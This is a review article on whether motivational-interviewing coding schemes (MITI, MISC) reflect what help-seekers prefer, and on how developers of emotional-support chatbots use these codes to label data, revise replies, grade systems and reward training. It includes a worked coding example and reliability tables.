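# Do expert ratings of counselling behaviour reflect what help-seekers prefer? Evidence and risks for dialogue models

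## What do counselling experts code, and what counts as a help-seeker's preference?

Counselling researchers often judge a conversation by having a trained rater code it. The rater works through a recording or transcript and, following a written scheme, assigns expert codes, which are either labels for each of the counsellor's utterances or scores for the whole session. Developers of emotional-support dialogue models, the chatbots that reply to people in distress, have borrowed these schemes, especially those from a counselling style called motivational interviewing (MI), to select training data and grade their models' replies. The help-seeker, whom studies of professional counselling call the client, usually has no part in the coding. Developers who rely on expert codes therefore need evidence for their assumption that help-seekers find the replies that experts code favourably helpful.

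Motivational interviewing (MI) is a way of talking with someone who is in two minds about changing a behaviour, such as a drinker who wants both to stop and to continue. Counsellors first used it in addiction treatment, but it has since spread to general healthcare and, as Gates, Phythian and Britt describe in *From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), to veterinary practice. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing, on the premise that people are more likely to change once they have put those reasons into words. A client's statements in favour of changing are called change talk, and those in favour of staying the same are called sustain talk. Gates and colleagues set out two hypotheses about why MI might work. The technical hypothesis is that the counsellor's behaviour brings out change talk, which strengthens the client's commitment and so leads to action. The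 relational hypothesis is that an empathic relationship that respects the client's autonomy makes the client more open to change, regardless of the particular sentences the counsellor and client exchange.

The everyday skills of MI are open questions, affirmations, summaries and reflections. A reflection restates some of what the client has just said. Other approaches to communication teach much the same skills, so MI's vocabulary is easy to apply to a chat about grief or loneliness in which nobody is trying to change a habit. The vocabulary has probably also spread because MI has detailed public coding manuals, from which developers can take a written definition of a good reply.

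### What MITI coders score

Researchers and trainers most often check motivational interviewing (MI) with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) describes it as a measure of how well or poorly a clinician is using MI. It is intended for verifying that counsellors in a clinical trial deliver MI, for giving practitioners feedback, and as one component in selecting people for training or jobs. The coder, who knows in advance which behaviour change the session is about, listens to a random 20-minute segment and produces two kinds of code.

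The first kind is the global rating, a single score from 1 to 5 for the whole segment. The coder starts at 3 and moves up or down on an overall impression. MITI 4 has four of these ratings:

- **Cultivating Change Talk:** how actively the counsellor encourages the client's own language in favour of the change.
- **Softening Sustain Talk:** how far the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons against changing. High scorers do not linger on how hard the change would be.
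- **Partnership:** how far the counsellor treats the client as an equal who holds most of the expertise about the change.
- **Empathy:** how well the counsellor grasps the client's perspective and conveys that grasp. A 5 requires signs of understanding what the client means but has not said.

Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to confuse Empathy with sympathy, warmth or support. A kind counsellor who repeatedly misunderstands the client should score low on Empathy.

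For the other kind of code, the behaviour count, the coder splits the counsellor's speech into utterances, each a complete thought, gives each utterance at most one of ten codes, and counts how often each code occurs. Questions form one code. A Simple Reflection adds little to what the client said, while a Complex Reflection adds substantial meaning or emphasis. Giving Information covers facts and opinions in a neutral tone. Three codes count as MI-adherent: Affirm (naming something specific and good about the client), Seeking Collaboration (sharing power, for instance by asking permission to raise a topic) and Emphasizing Autonomy (stating that the decision is the client's). Two count as MI-non-adherent: Confront, which covers arguing, blaming and warning, and Persuade, which includes any advice given without acknowledging that the client may ignore it. If the client has asked for the advice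 or agreed to hear it, the coder records Persuade with Permission, which counts as neither.

Coders can assign each code only once per volley, meaning one uninterrupted stretch of counsellor speech, so three questions in a row count as one. When unsure, they mostly choose the less favourable option. For example, they code a doubtful Complex Reflection as a Simple one, and they do not code a doubtful Affirm as an Affirm. They leave much ordinary speech uncoded.

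The coder computes summary scores from these codes. The table compares the current thresholds with those of the previous version, MITI 3.1.1, which many researchers have used.

| Summary score | How coders compute it | MITI 4.2.1: fair / good | MITI 3.1.1: beginning proficiency / competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational score | Mean of Partnership and Empathy | 3.5 / 4 | No such score |
| Technical score | Mean of Cultivating Change Talk and Softening Sustain Talk | 3 / 4 | No such score |
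| Average global rating | Mean of the global ratings | No such score | 3.5 / 4 |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | All reflections ÷ all questions | 1:1 / 2:1 | 1:1 / 2:1 |
| Share of complex reflections | Complex reflections ÷ all reflections | 40% / 50% | 40% / 50% |
| Share of open questions | Open questions ÷ all questions | No such score | 50% / 70% |
| MI-adherent behaviour | 4.2.1: a plain total. 3.1.1: adherent ÷ (adherent + non-adherent) | No threshold | 90% / 100% |

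The thresholds come from expert consensus. Moyers and colleagues warn that no normative or validity data yet support them, and they set none for the MI-adherent and MI-non-adherent totals. In an appendix, however, they judge that there was enough evidence to carry over the two reflection thresholds from the earlier version. Gates and colleagues are more doubtful, citing several studies in which clients' change talk and behaviour followed the pattern that MI theory predicts even though the practitioners fell short of the thresholds. A chatbot that reaches two reflections per question has met a standard that specialists thought reasonable, but the figure should not be read as the point at which clients start to feel better heard.

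The scheme also assumes that there is a behaviour to change. According to Moyers and colleagues, it has limited value where the goal is not a behaviour, where the clinician does not want to steer the client, or where the clinician deliberately does no more than build rapport and find a focus. Counsellors who are right not to steer may still get low scores. For plain listening, the manual recommends keeping only Partnership, Empathy and the counts of questions, reflections, and adherent and non-adherent behaviours. The developer of a chatbot for bereaved people can therefore justify using those measures, but has little reason to use the technical score.

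The "experts" who code counselling sessions need not be experienced clinicians. Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2010) report in *Revised Global Scales*, the manual of MITI 3.1.1, that coders typically need 40 hours of training to agree well enough with one another, and that in their laboratory clinical experience did not predict who would learn the task easily or do it well. Moyers, Rowell and colleagues (2016) revised the scheme in *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)* to cover attention to clients' language, support for autonomy and the use of persuasion. To test the new version, they trained four undergraduates, none of them a professional, and had them review 50 audiotapes of real treatment sessions. Most of the expertise is therefore in the manual, and a coder who marks a piece of advice as Persuade is applying a rule and may privately think the advice was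 good.

### MISC and the older versions of MITI

Dialogue researchers often combine MITI with its parent scheme, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), and with earlier versions of MITI. This can mislead because similar labels mean different things.

MISC dates from 1997 and codes both the counsellor and the client. In version 2.1, which Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008) describe in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, coders go through a session three times: once for global ratings, once for the counsellor's behaviour and once for the client's. The global ratings run from 1 to 7. Three concern the counsellor (Acceptance, Empathy and MI Spirit), and one concerns how deeply the client explores personal matters. In *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, Houck, Moyers and colleagues moved to 5-point scales, raised the number of counsellor ratings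 to six, and had coders preserve the order of utterances, so that researchers can see what a client said straight after a reflection. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills*, a study of MI training, reports that the original scheme has more than 30 variables and describes it as labour-intensive and expensive to use.

MITI is a shorter scheme derived from MISC, in which coders go through the tape once and code only the counsellor. They no longer measure client change talk, according to CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, the scheme's home page at the University of New Mexico's addiction research centre. This matters for the question of preference because a transcript coded with MISC carries at least some record of how the client responded. MITI also has no counterpart to MISC's Acceptance rating, which reflects unconditional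 positive regard and is probably the closest either scheme comes to scoring comfort.

MITI 4 differs from MITI 3.1.1 more than their matching reflection thresholds suggest. The older manual has five global ratings (Evocation, Collaboration, Autonomy/Support, Direction and Empathy), separates open from closed questions, and pools all MI-adherent behaviour in one category. That category includes sympathy, and the 2010 manual gives "I know it's really hard to stop drinking" as an example. The 2015 manual uses the same sentence, but about smoking, as an example of support that coders leave uncoded. A question about what the client has already heard on a topic also changed category, from MI-adherent to Question. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst state that the new summary scores are not comparable with the old ones.

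Work on AI counsellors sometimes mixes the schemes. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025), for example, has a language model pick its reply strategies from MISC and uses MITI to grade the resulting sessions. This is legitimate, but a reader who sees "MI-adherent" in a results table has to find out which manual defined it.

### A worked example

In an invented chat, a woman writes that she has not answered her friends' messages since her father died in the spring, and that they must have given up on her by now. After the supporter's first reply, she says that it has been four months, that she opens the messages, panics and closes them, and that her friend Ana still writes every Sunday. After the second reply, she adds that she lies awake composing answers. After the third, she objects that Ana would only ask how she has been. The table shows the supporter's replies and how a coder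 could label them under each version of MITI.

| Reply | Supporter's words | MITI 4.2.1 | MITI 3.1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'm so sorry. Losing your dad is really hard. | No code | MI-adherent (support) |
| 1 | You miss your friends, and you're afraid you've left it too long. | Complex Reflection | Complex reflection |
| 1 | How long has this been going on? | Question | Closed question |
| 2 | You open them and then you panic. | Simple Reflection | Simple reflection |
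| 2 | You keep opening them even though it scares you, and that takes courage. | Affirm | MI-adherent (affirm) |
| 3 | You should just send Ana a short text tonight. | Persuade | MI-non-adherent (advise) |
| 4 | You dread having to explain, and you want Ana back in your life. | Complex Reflection | Complex reflection |
| 4 | Whether you write, and when, is up to you. | Emphasizing Autonomy | MI-adherent (emphasise control) |
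| 4 | What would you want her to know? | Question | Open question |

Under MITI 4.2.1, the supporter makes three reflections and asks two questions, a ratio of 1.5:1, which meets the threshold for fair but not for good. Two of the three reflections are complex (67%), which passes the threshold for good. Two behaviours count as MI-adherent and one as MI-non-adherent. Under MITI 3.1.1, the same text has three adherent behaviours and one non-adherent, and the resulting 75% is below even beginning proficiency. Half of the questions are open, which just reaches beginning proficiency.

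The global ratings require judgement, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the coder names "answering her friends" as the change goal and gives 3 for Cultivating Change Talk, 4 for Softening Sustain Talk, 3 for Partnership (because of the unasked-for advice) and 4 for Empathy. The technical and relational scores are then both (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5, which is at least fair. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst advise coding only behaviour counts in sessions of two to five minutes, and four short replies hardly amount to more than that. Even the counts are unstable on so little text. Without the question in the first reply, the ratio would rise from 1.5:1 to 3:1. The designers developed the scheme for 20 minutes of conversation, far more than a single chatbot message.

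If the supporter in the chat dropped the condolence that opens the first reply, no MITI 4.2.1 count would change, although a grieving person might well notice its absence more than anything else in the reply. If the woman instead asked "What should I do?" just before the third reply, the same advice would be coded as Persuade with Permission, and the non-adherent total would fall to zero. Under MITI 3.1.1, where a direct request implies permission, a coder could count the advice as MI-adherent, which would raise the supporter's score from 75% to 100%. In this respect the codes do reflect what the help-seeker wants, provided that she says so. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, object that such ratios capture only part of counselling quality, because the right move depends on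 the client, the context and the timing.

### Five meanings of preference

The woman in the example could report at least five different things that might count as preferring this supporter to another.

Before the chat begins, a help-seeker can choose the kind of help she wants, for example someone to listen rather than give advice. She has not yet received that help, so her choice depends on how she imagines each kind, and she may not like what she chose once she gets it.

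A help-seeker can also choose between two replies to her own message. This format suits the training of language models, which can learn from pairs of better and worse replies. However, both replies may be poor, and she chooses before either has had any effect.

When help-seekers rate their satisfaction afterwards, they are scoring the whole conversation. A fast response or relief at having told anyone at all may raise the score, though neither has much to do with how the supporter phrased things.

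Perceived empathy is narrower and measures how well the help-seeker felt understood. For the similarly named MITI empathy rating, a coder judges from outside whether the supporter seems to have grasped her meaning. The reply "You miss your friends" goes beyond what she wrote, and a coder may credit it as insight, although only she knows whether it is true.

The fifth measure is a later judgement of benefit, given when someone asks her weeks afterwards whether the conversation helped. By then she may have found advice that irritated her useful, or decided that a pleasant chat achieved nothing. Her memory and whatever else happened in those weeks also affect her answer.

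All five differ from measured outcomes, such as whether she wrote to Ana or how her score on a depression questionnaire changed between two dates. Preference measures concern the help, while outcome measures concern her condition. Both can be subjective, since she fills in the questionnaire herself. People can value a conversation that changes nothing, or improve after one they disliked.

Many studies of AI replies recruit third-party raters, who judge an answer to somebody else's problem. Their choices may resemble those of help-seekers, but this needs to be tested. A study that links expert codes to one of the five measures also does not show whether the codes are linked to the other four, which would need their own data.

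### What would make a code a valid proxy

A proxy is a measure used in place of what one cares about because it is easier to obtain. Three terms from psychological measurement help judge whether expert codes can be a proxy for help-seekers' preferences.

Reliability means consistency, which for codes is chiefly inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent coders give the same session the same codes. When it is low, there is little point in asking what the codes relate to. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, which reports a trial that used MITI, excluded all five global ratings from its analysis because raters agreed on them too little, and relied on the behaviour counts instead.

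Unreliability also limits how strong a relationship anyone can observe. In classical test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B).

Suppose an expert code has a reliability of 0.6 and a preference rating has a reliability of 0.7. Even if the two underlying qualities were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation in the data would be √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65. A modest correlation between experts and help-seekers may therefore reflect noisy measurement as well as real disagreement, and readers cannot separate the two if a study does not report reliability.

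Convergent validity is agreement between two measures meant to capture the same thing. If MITI Empathy and clients' own ratings of empathy both measure how well the counsellor understood the client, they should correlate. Criterion validity is a measure's relationship with an outside standard that matters, measured at the same time or later. Here the standard could be any of the five preferences or an outcome. A code might predict drinking six months later without predicting which reply a person would choose today.

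An expert code is a valid proxy for preference only if coders agree on it and it tracks a stated preference measure that help-seekers themselves supplied about the same replies or sessions. The evidence must also make the same kind of comparison as the developer. A developer who filters or ranks replies needs to know which of two replies to one message the help-seeker will prefer. Even if counsellors with high Empathy scores have more satisfied clients on average, this does not establish that a help-seeker will prefer the higher-coded reply. The relationship should also hold for the people and problems the model will be used for, since MI was developed mostly with clients who had a habit to change.

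A correlation between a code and help-seekers' preferences would still not be enough to justify training a model toward that code. Developers also need evidence that deliberately increasing the coded behaviour makes help-seekers prefer the replies. For example, reflections might correlate with satisfaction only because attentive counsellors both reflect often and do other things that clients value. Adding reflections to a model's replies would then raise its score without helping the people it talks to. An experiment can test this by giving help-seekers replies that differ in the coded feature and in as little else as possible.

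MITI's main purpose is to check treatment fidelity, that is, whether a counsellor who is supposed to be delivering MI is doing so. None of these requirements tests how well it does that. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a randomized trial of MI training, calls MITI the criterion standard for assessing a practitioner's MI skill. A session can be faithful MI and still annoy the client, and a coder who scores it highly has made no mistake. If the codes turn out to track preference poorly, that would count against using them to stand in for help-seekers, but not against using them to measure fidelity.

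## How are expert codes used to build and judge dialogue models?

Besides checking fidelity, dialogue researchers use expert codes to label training data, rewrite replies that score badly, tell a model what kind of utterance to produce next, send weak replies back for revision during a chat, grade finished systems and, most recently, reward models during training. Help-seekers' views could inform each of these steps but rarely do. Developers who want a help-seeker's reaction often simulate one with another language model.

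### Labelling data

Developers of support chatbots have few real counselling transcripts to train on, because most are kept private. Online forums offer plenty of text, but peers write most of the replies. In *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, Welivita and Pu (2022) examined how closely peers' replies resemble those of counsellors. They drew 1,000 exchanges from CounselChat, a website where professional counsellors answer users' questions, and 1,000 dialogues from eight Reddit forums about distress. Twelve trained counsellors, hired through the freelancing site UpWork, gave each of the 17,261 sentences in the replies one of 15 labels.

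The label set combines labels from MITI 2.0 and MITI 4.2.1 with two of its own, Self-Disclose and Other. Sympathy therefore counts as MI-adherent under the label Support, although MITI 4.2.1 leaves it uncoded. MITI counts each code once per volley, but these annotators labelled every sentence of a written reply, so a writer who spreads one suggestion over four sentences can receive four advice labels. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) applies a similar mixture of MI codes and extra labels to chats between members and listeners.

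Two counsellors first labelled each sentence independently. They chose the same label for 41% of the sentences, which gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The four annotators with the best agreement records then judged the disputed sentences. For each sentence, a judge saw the context and both labels, and picked one of the two or, if neither fitted, another label. This raised kappa to 0.53. Welivita and Pu then discarded one label from a weaker annotator for each of 841 unresolved sentences and asked a judge again. Kappa rose to 0.55, and 97% of the sentences ended up with an agreed label.

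The adjudication probably made the labels more accurate, but the higher kappa is weak evidence of how well counsellors agree when they work alone, because the judges had already seen the labels they were choosing between. The figure of 0.34 is a better measure of that agreement. Annotators most often confused Complex Reflection with Give Information. In the CounselChat replies, they also had trouble distinguishing advice given with permission from advice given without it, a distinction that much of the later work relies on.

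The table gives the main counts. The percentages are shares of all labelled sentences from each group, calculated from the published counts.

| Label | Counsellors (CounselChat) | Peers (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|
| Give Information | 3,643 (38%) | 1,213 (17%) |
| Advise without Permission | 1,414 (15%) | 871 (12%) |
| Advise with Permission | 417 (4%) | 67 (1%) |
| Support | 418 (4%) | 815 (11%) |
| Affirm | 428 (4%) | 517 (7%) |
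| Reflections, simple and complex | 1,036 (11%) | 814 (11%) |
| Questions, open and closed | 764 (8%) | 617 (9%) |
| Self-Disclose | 174 (2%) | 1,216 (17%) |

Peers gave more support and affirmation than counsellors and talked far more about themselves, while counsellors gave more information and advice. Welivita and Pu report that counsellors used 20 to 30% more reflections, and they recommend increasing reflections in peer data. But that comparison uses raw counts, and the counsellors wrote longer replies. Per sentence, peers reflected and asked questions about as often as counsellors did.

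The annotators labelled 77% of the counsellors' advice and 93% of the peers' advice as given without permission. Welivita and Pu call this a mistake on the counsellors' part. The medium may explain some of it, because someone answering a post cannot ask for permission and wait for the reply. CounselChat users had also come to the site with a question, and the dataset's definition of Advise with Permission includes advice that the speaker directly asked for. The annotators evidently did not treat most posts as such a request. The labels do not show whether the people who posted wanted the advice.

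Welivita and Pu recommend including more open questions, reflections and information in the training data, asking permission before giving advice, and removing confrontations, orders and warnings. They expect people to see a chatbot as more effective after these changes, but they did not test this by training a chatbot or asking help-seekers. For the client's view, they rely on earlier research, such as a study linking reflections to perceived empathy and another in which closed questions were rated less helpful. Some of the Reddit dialogues continue past one reply and may include the original poster's reaction, but the annotators labelled only the listeners' sentences.

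Other researchers have since used the labels for purposes further from MITI's own. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) includes two tasks from the dataset among 18 "empathy" tasks, and tests whether training a model on one of the 18 helps it with another. One of the two tasks is to predict the specific counselling behaviour, and the other is to predict only whether a sentence is MI-adherent. The paper classes the yes/no task as an abstraction because it groups behaviours that relate to empathy without an explicit link to its components. Across all 18 tasks, training on those that directly predicted defined parts of a construct helped with other tasks more often than training on the rest. Treating an adherence label as an empathy score also departs from MITI, which rates Empathy separately.

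### Rewriting replies

In 2022 Welivita and Pu planned to follow the dataset with a classifier that would find unfavourable sentences and a rephraser that would repair some of them. They presented the rephraser in *Boosting Distress Support Dialogue Responses with Motivational Interviewing Strategy* (2023). They fine-tuned two language models, Blender and GPT-3, to turn "advise without permission" into "advise with permission". They made artificial before-and-after pairs to avoid paying people to write them. Automatic measures and human raters assessed whether the rewritten sentences had the intended style and kept the original content. A rewrite can meet both criteria even if the person who asked for help would not prefer it.

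In the invented chat about the bereaved woman, the supporter wrote, "You should just send Ana a short text tonight." A rephraser might produce "If it feels right to you, you could send Ana a short text tonight." Under MITI 4.2.1, the sentence's code would change from Persuade to Persuade with Permission, although the advice is the same. The woman might find the second version gentler or padded. Developers could easily test this with the pairs a rephraser produces.

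Rewording also supplies only part of what the code stands for. Under the MITI rules that Zhu and colleagues reproduce in their prompts, a "condition of permission" may last for several minutes, but it ends if the counsellor changes the topic, becomes more directive or starts prescribing a plan without asking again. Emphasising collaboration or autonomy also counts as a sign of permission under these rules, so a counsellor can receive the better code for using such a phrase even though the client has agreed to nothing.

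### Steering what the model writes next

With large language models, developers can choose a code before the model writes the reply. *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning* (2024) presents DIIR, a system that learns written rules from example sessions. One model proposes a rule for a given moment, another writes a reply under that rule, and a third checks whether the reply does the same thing as the real therapist's. If it does, the system stores the rule with a description of the situation, such as a client acknowledging how hard change is despite making progress. In a new conversation, it retrieves the rule that fits best. The therapist's reply is the standard throughout, regardless of how the client reacted to it.

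Sun, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies*, give a model the last few utterances and the MISC definitions, without the stored rules. The model first predicts which code the therapist should use next, then writes an utterance that follows the prediction. For comparison, a standard prompt gives the model only the dialogue and an instruction to continue it.

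GPT-4 predicted the human therapist's code in 50% of cases on AnnoMI, a public set of MI transcripts annotated with one broad code per utterance, and in 34% of cases on a second dataset with several finer codes per utterance. However, six MI experts judged that GPT-4's codes suited the context and MI principles better than the therapists' codes. Several codes can therefore be reasonable at the same point in a conversation, which is a problem for any method that scores a model by how well it matches a reference.

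Sun and colleagues also had 55 lay evaluators rate the utterances, and describe these ratings as offering the client's perspective, although the evaluators were third parties to the conversations. The lay evaluators rated GPT-4's replies to the standard prompt as more empathetic than its strategy-guided replies, whereas the experts judged the guided replies to be more in line with MI.

CAMI, the counsellor agent that Yang and colleagues built, pays more attention to the client, at least in its design. Before each reply it works through four modules:

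1. **State inference.** A language model estimates how ready the client is to change: not considering it, weighing it up, or preparing to act.
2. **Topic exploration.** The agent looks for a subject that motivates this client, such as health or family. It moves through a tree with 5 broad topics, 14 narrower ones and 59 specific ones, going deeper when the client responds well and backing out when the client loses interest.
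3. **Strategy selection.** The model picks up to two MISC codes for the next turn.
4. **Generation and ranking.** If it has picked two codes, it writes one reply for each and one that combines them, then keeps whichever is most coherent with the conversation.

The client's reactions thus influence which topic comes up and when, but not what counts as a good reply, which still depends on MISC and the model's judgement of coherence.

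### Revising replies during the chat

A developer can also check each reply before it reaches the user, without changing the model. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Responder, which drafts the reply, with a Judge, a language model that scores the draft on MITI 4. The Judge looks at the four most recent turns and either sends the draft out unchanged (ALLOW) or returns it to the Responder with a note on what to improve (REVISE), such as too little reflective listening or overly directive phrasing. In the main experiments, the Responder revises a draft at most once.

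The thresholds come from 259 MI sessions between humans, which trained annotators had sorted into 155 of high quality and 104 of low quality. For each MITI measure, the threshold is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The Judge gave the high-quality sessions an average Empathy score of 3.62 and the low-quality sessions 2.07, so the threshold is about 2.85. The average numbers of reflections per question were 0.88 and 0.37, so the threshold is about 0.63, well below the 1:1 ratio rated fair in the MITI manual. A draft must reach the threshold on every measure to pass.

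Kim and colleagues compared this Judge with a generic one that checked for safety, helpfulness and empathy without the MITI guidelines. The generic Judge sent back 0.39% of replies, and the MITI Judge sent back 32.67%. They conclude that generic judges miss clinically meaningful problems. But the rates could also be the same if most of the drafts were acceptable and the MITI Judge was enforcing a style. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence from outside the MITI scheme.

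With the MITI Judge, the most recent of the five Responder models that Kim and colleagues tested went from 1.2 reflections per question to 5.6. It also asked half as many questions per turn and sought collaboration more than twice as often. These gains should be read with caution because the same Judge both prompted the revisions and graded the finished conversations. Kim and colleagues checked the Judge against a clinician co-author's coding of 50 of the human sessions. The rank correlations were mostly above 0.5 and reached 0.83 for the technical score, but the correlation for the share of complex reflections was only 0.21.

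No help-seeker took part. A language model simulated the client, using emotions, beliefs and recurring stories that another model had extracted from the transcripts. Mental health professionals rated a sample of replies before and after revision and preferred the revised ones on most scales. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these raters were not help-seekers and leave perceived empathy and trust to future user studies. The transcripts also come from behaviour-change counselling, so it is uncertain how well the thresholds apply to the broader mental health support the system is meant to provide.

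### Grading finished systems

Human coding is slow, so developers increasingly automate it. *GPTCoach* (2024) describes a chatbot for physical activity coaching and uses a language model to assign motivational interviewing (MI) codes to the chatbot's replies. It groups the codes as MI-consistent, neutral or MI-inconsistent. The coding showed that the chatbot still gave advice without permission, which the paper treats as a departure from MI principles.

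Yang and colleagues grade CAMI in more steps. GPT-4o plays 38 clients modelled on AnnoMI sessions, and each client talks to CAMI five times. A classifier trained on Welivita and Pu's 2022 dataset proposes five likely labels for each thing CAMI says, GPT-4o picks one, and a program computes the ratios. GPT-4o also gives the global ratings. Any doubts about the labels in the 2022 dataset, including how they separate the two kinds of advice, therefore apply to the grade too.

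Reading one ratio at a time can also mislead. When CAMI ran on GPT-4o, 99% of its questions were open, far above the 70% that the older MITI manual required for competency. But it made only 0.56 reflections per question, below the threshold for even beginning proficiency. Yang and colleagues noticed that nearly every reply from the agents they tested contained a question. Three of the co-authors, two of them with strong counselling credentials, rated a small sample by hand. The experts commented that CAMI kept reflecting on the positive side of the client's problem behaviour, a fault that none of the ratios capture.

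Yang and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of simulated clients who became more motivated by the end of the session. CAMI on GPT-4o reached 53%, against 32% for the same model with a simple MI prompt. Each simulated client has a preset topic that motivates it, and CAMI includes a module that searches for such topics. Without that module, the success rate fell to 38%. This shows that the search works on clients built this way. Although the success rate looks more like an outcome measure than the ratios do, it is unknown how real people would respond or whether they would enjoy having someone search for their motives.

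### Using codes as a training reward

Once a program can grade replies, developers can use its grades to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a numerical reward for each reply it produces and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of replies that receive higher rewards. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely.

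*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) trains a reward model to predict the preferences between counselling replies in a dataset called PsyCoPref. In the iterative version, the model being trained writes eight replies to each client message. The reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's replies with its own under a set of written counselling principles, and chose the trained model's in 77% of cases, even when the replies had similar lengths. This comparison measures how well the replies follow the principles, and no clients took part in it.

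Two systems from 2026 take their rewards more directly from MI. *MIThinker* (2026) trains a model to write a short thought before the counsellor speaks, covering the MI strategy to use and the client's state of mind. Its reward is the sum of three scores, for correct format, for matching the strategies and assessments in a reference thought, and for reasonableness. A model trained on human preferences scores reasonableness, but those preferences concern the quality of reasoning in general. The matching score has the same problem that Sun and colleagues encountered, since a thought can differ from the reference and still suit the moment.

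*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the MITI 4.2.1 global ratings for Cultivating Change Talk, Softening Sustain Talk and Empathy as its reward. The coach model proposes several replies at each decision point, a client model answers each one, and a language-model judge scores the coach on a five-point scale where 3 means neutral MI behaviour. The training keeps the three scores separate, so a high score on one does not simply cancel a low score on another. It also trains the client model, which makes it harder for the coach to score well, but the help-seeker is still simulated. The first two ratings apply only when the client has a behaviour to change, as is normally the case in health coaching.

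Researchers have begun to question such rewards. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) considers whether preference optimisation might make MI counsellor models more attuned to the client but less persistent in pursuing the goal. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against rewarding every turn of a conversation by the same rubric, because one person may need reassurance at first, understanding later and practical guidance after that. The same objection applies to a MITI-based reward with constant priorities.

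*RLVER* (2025) replaces expert codes with emotion scores. A simulated user generates these scores during the conversation, and the model learns to raise them. Of these rewards, this one is the closest to a rating from the person receiving support, but its usefulness depends on whether the scores change when a real person's feelings would.

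## Do experts agree with one another?

When two experts give the same reply different scores, at most one score can match the help-seeker's own. Agreement among experts therefore limits how closely their codes can track preference, whatever help-seekers prefer. The attenuation formula given earlier, which describes how unreliability shrinks an observed correlation, quantifies this limit.

Suppose a single expert's scores have a reliability of 0.25, a typical figure in two of the studies below, and help-seekers' ratings have a reliability of 0.60. Even if the underlying judgements matched perfectly, the expected correlation between the scores and the ratings would be √(0.25 × 0.60), or about 0.39. If the true correlation were 0.5, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.19.

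Most of the researchers cited here report reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor, values from 0.60 are good and values from 0.75 are excellent. The usual version for a single rater, ICC(2,1), counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. That is too harsh a test for a developer who only needs to know which of two replies is better, because a strict and a lenient expert can still rank them in the same order. For example, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), a study of language-model judges, reports ICCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for consistent ranking on empathy and helpfulness, but only 0.29 to 0.74 for absolute agreement.

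### Coders who follow a tested manual

Trained coders do considerably better than 0.25. Their empathy ratings had an ICC of 0.60 in the "Rate My Therapist" data, a set of recorded drug and alcohol counselling sessions. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) cites published kappas of about 0.65 to 0.75 for MISC and 0.60 to 0.75 for MITI, but agreement on individual codes can be weaker than these summary ranges suggest. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) notes that coders in earlier MITI studies reached only fair agreement on some dimensions, even after about 40 hours of training.

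Being a professional does not seem to replace that training. The counsellors in Welivita and Pu's study reached a kappa of only 0.34 when they labelled sentences independently. Many evaluations of AI replies still rely on clinicians who have had a short briefing, or no briefing, on a new rubric.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such clinicians agree. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users whose problems ranged from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. They varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one.

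The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences, but agreement was still poor on every factor. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column of the table shows the difference between the highest and lowest of the three psychiatrists' average scores, calculated from the published averages.

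| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Gap between raters' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 1.69 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 0.82 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 1.25 |
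| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 0.73 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 0.40 |

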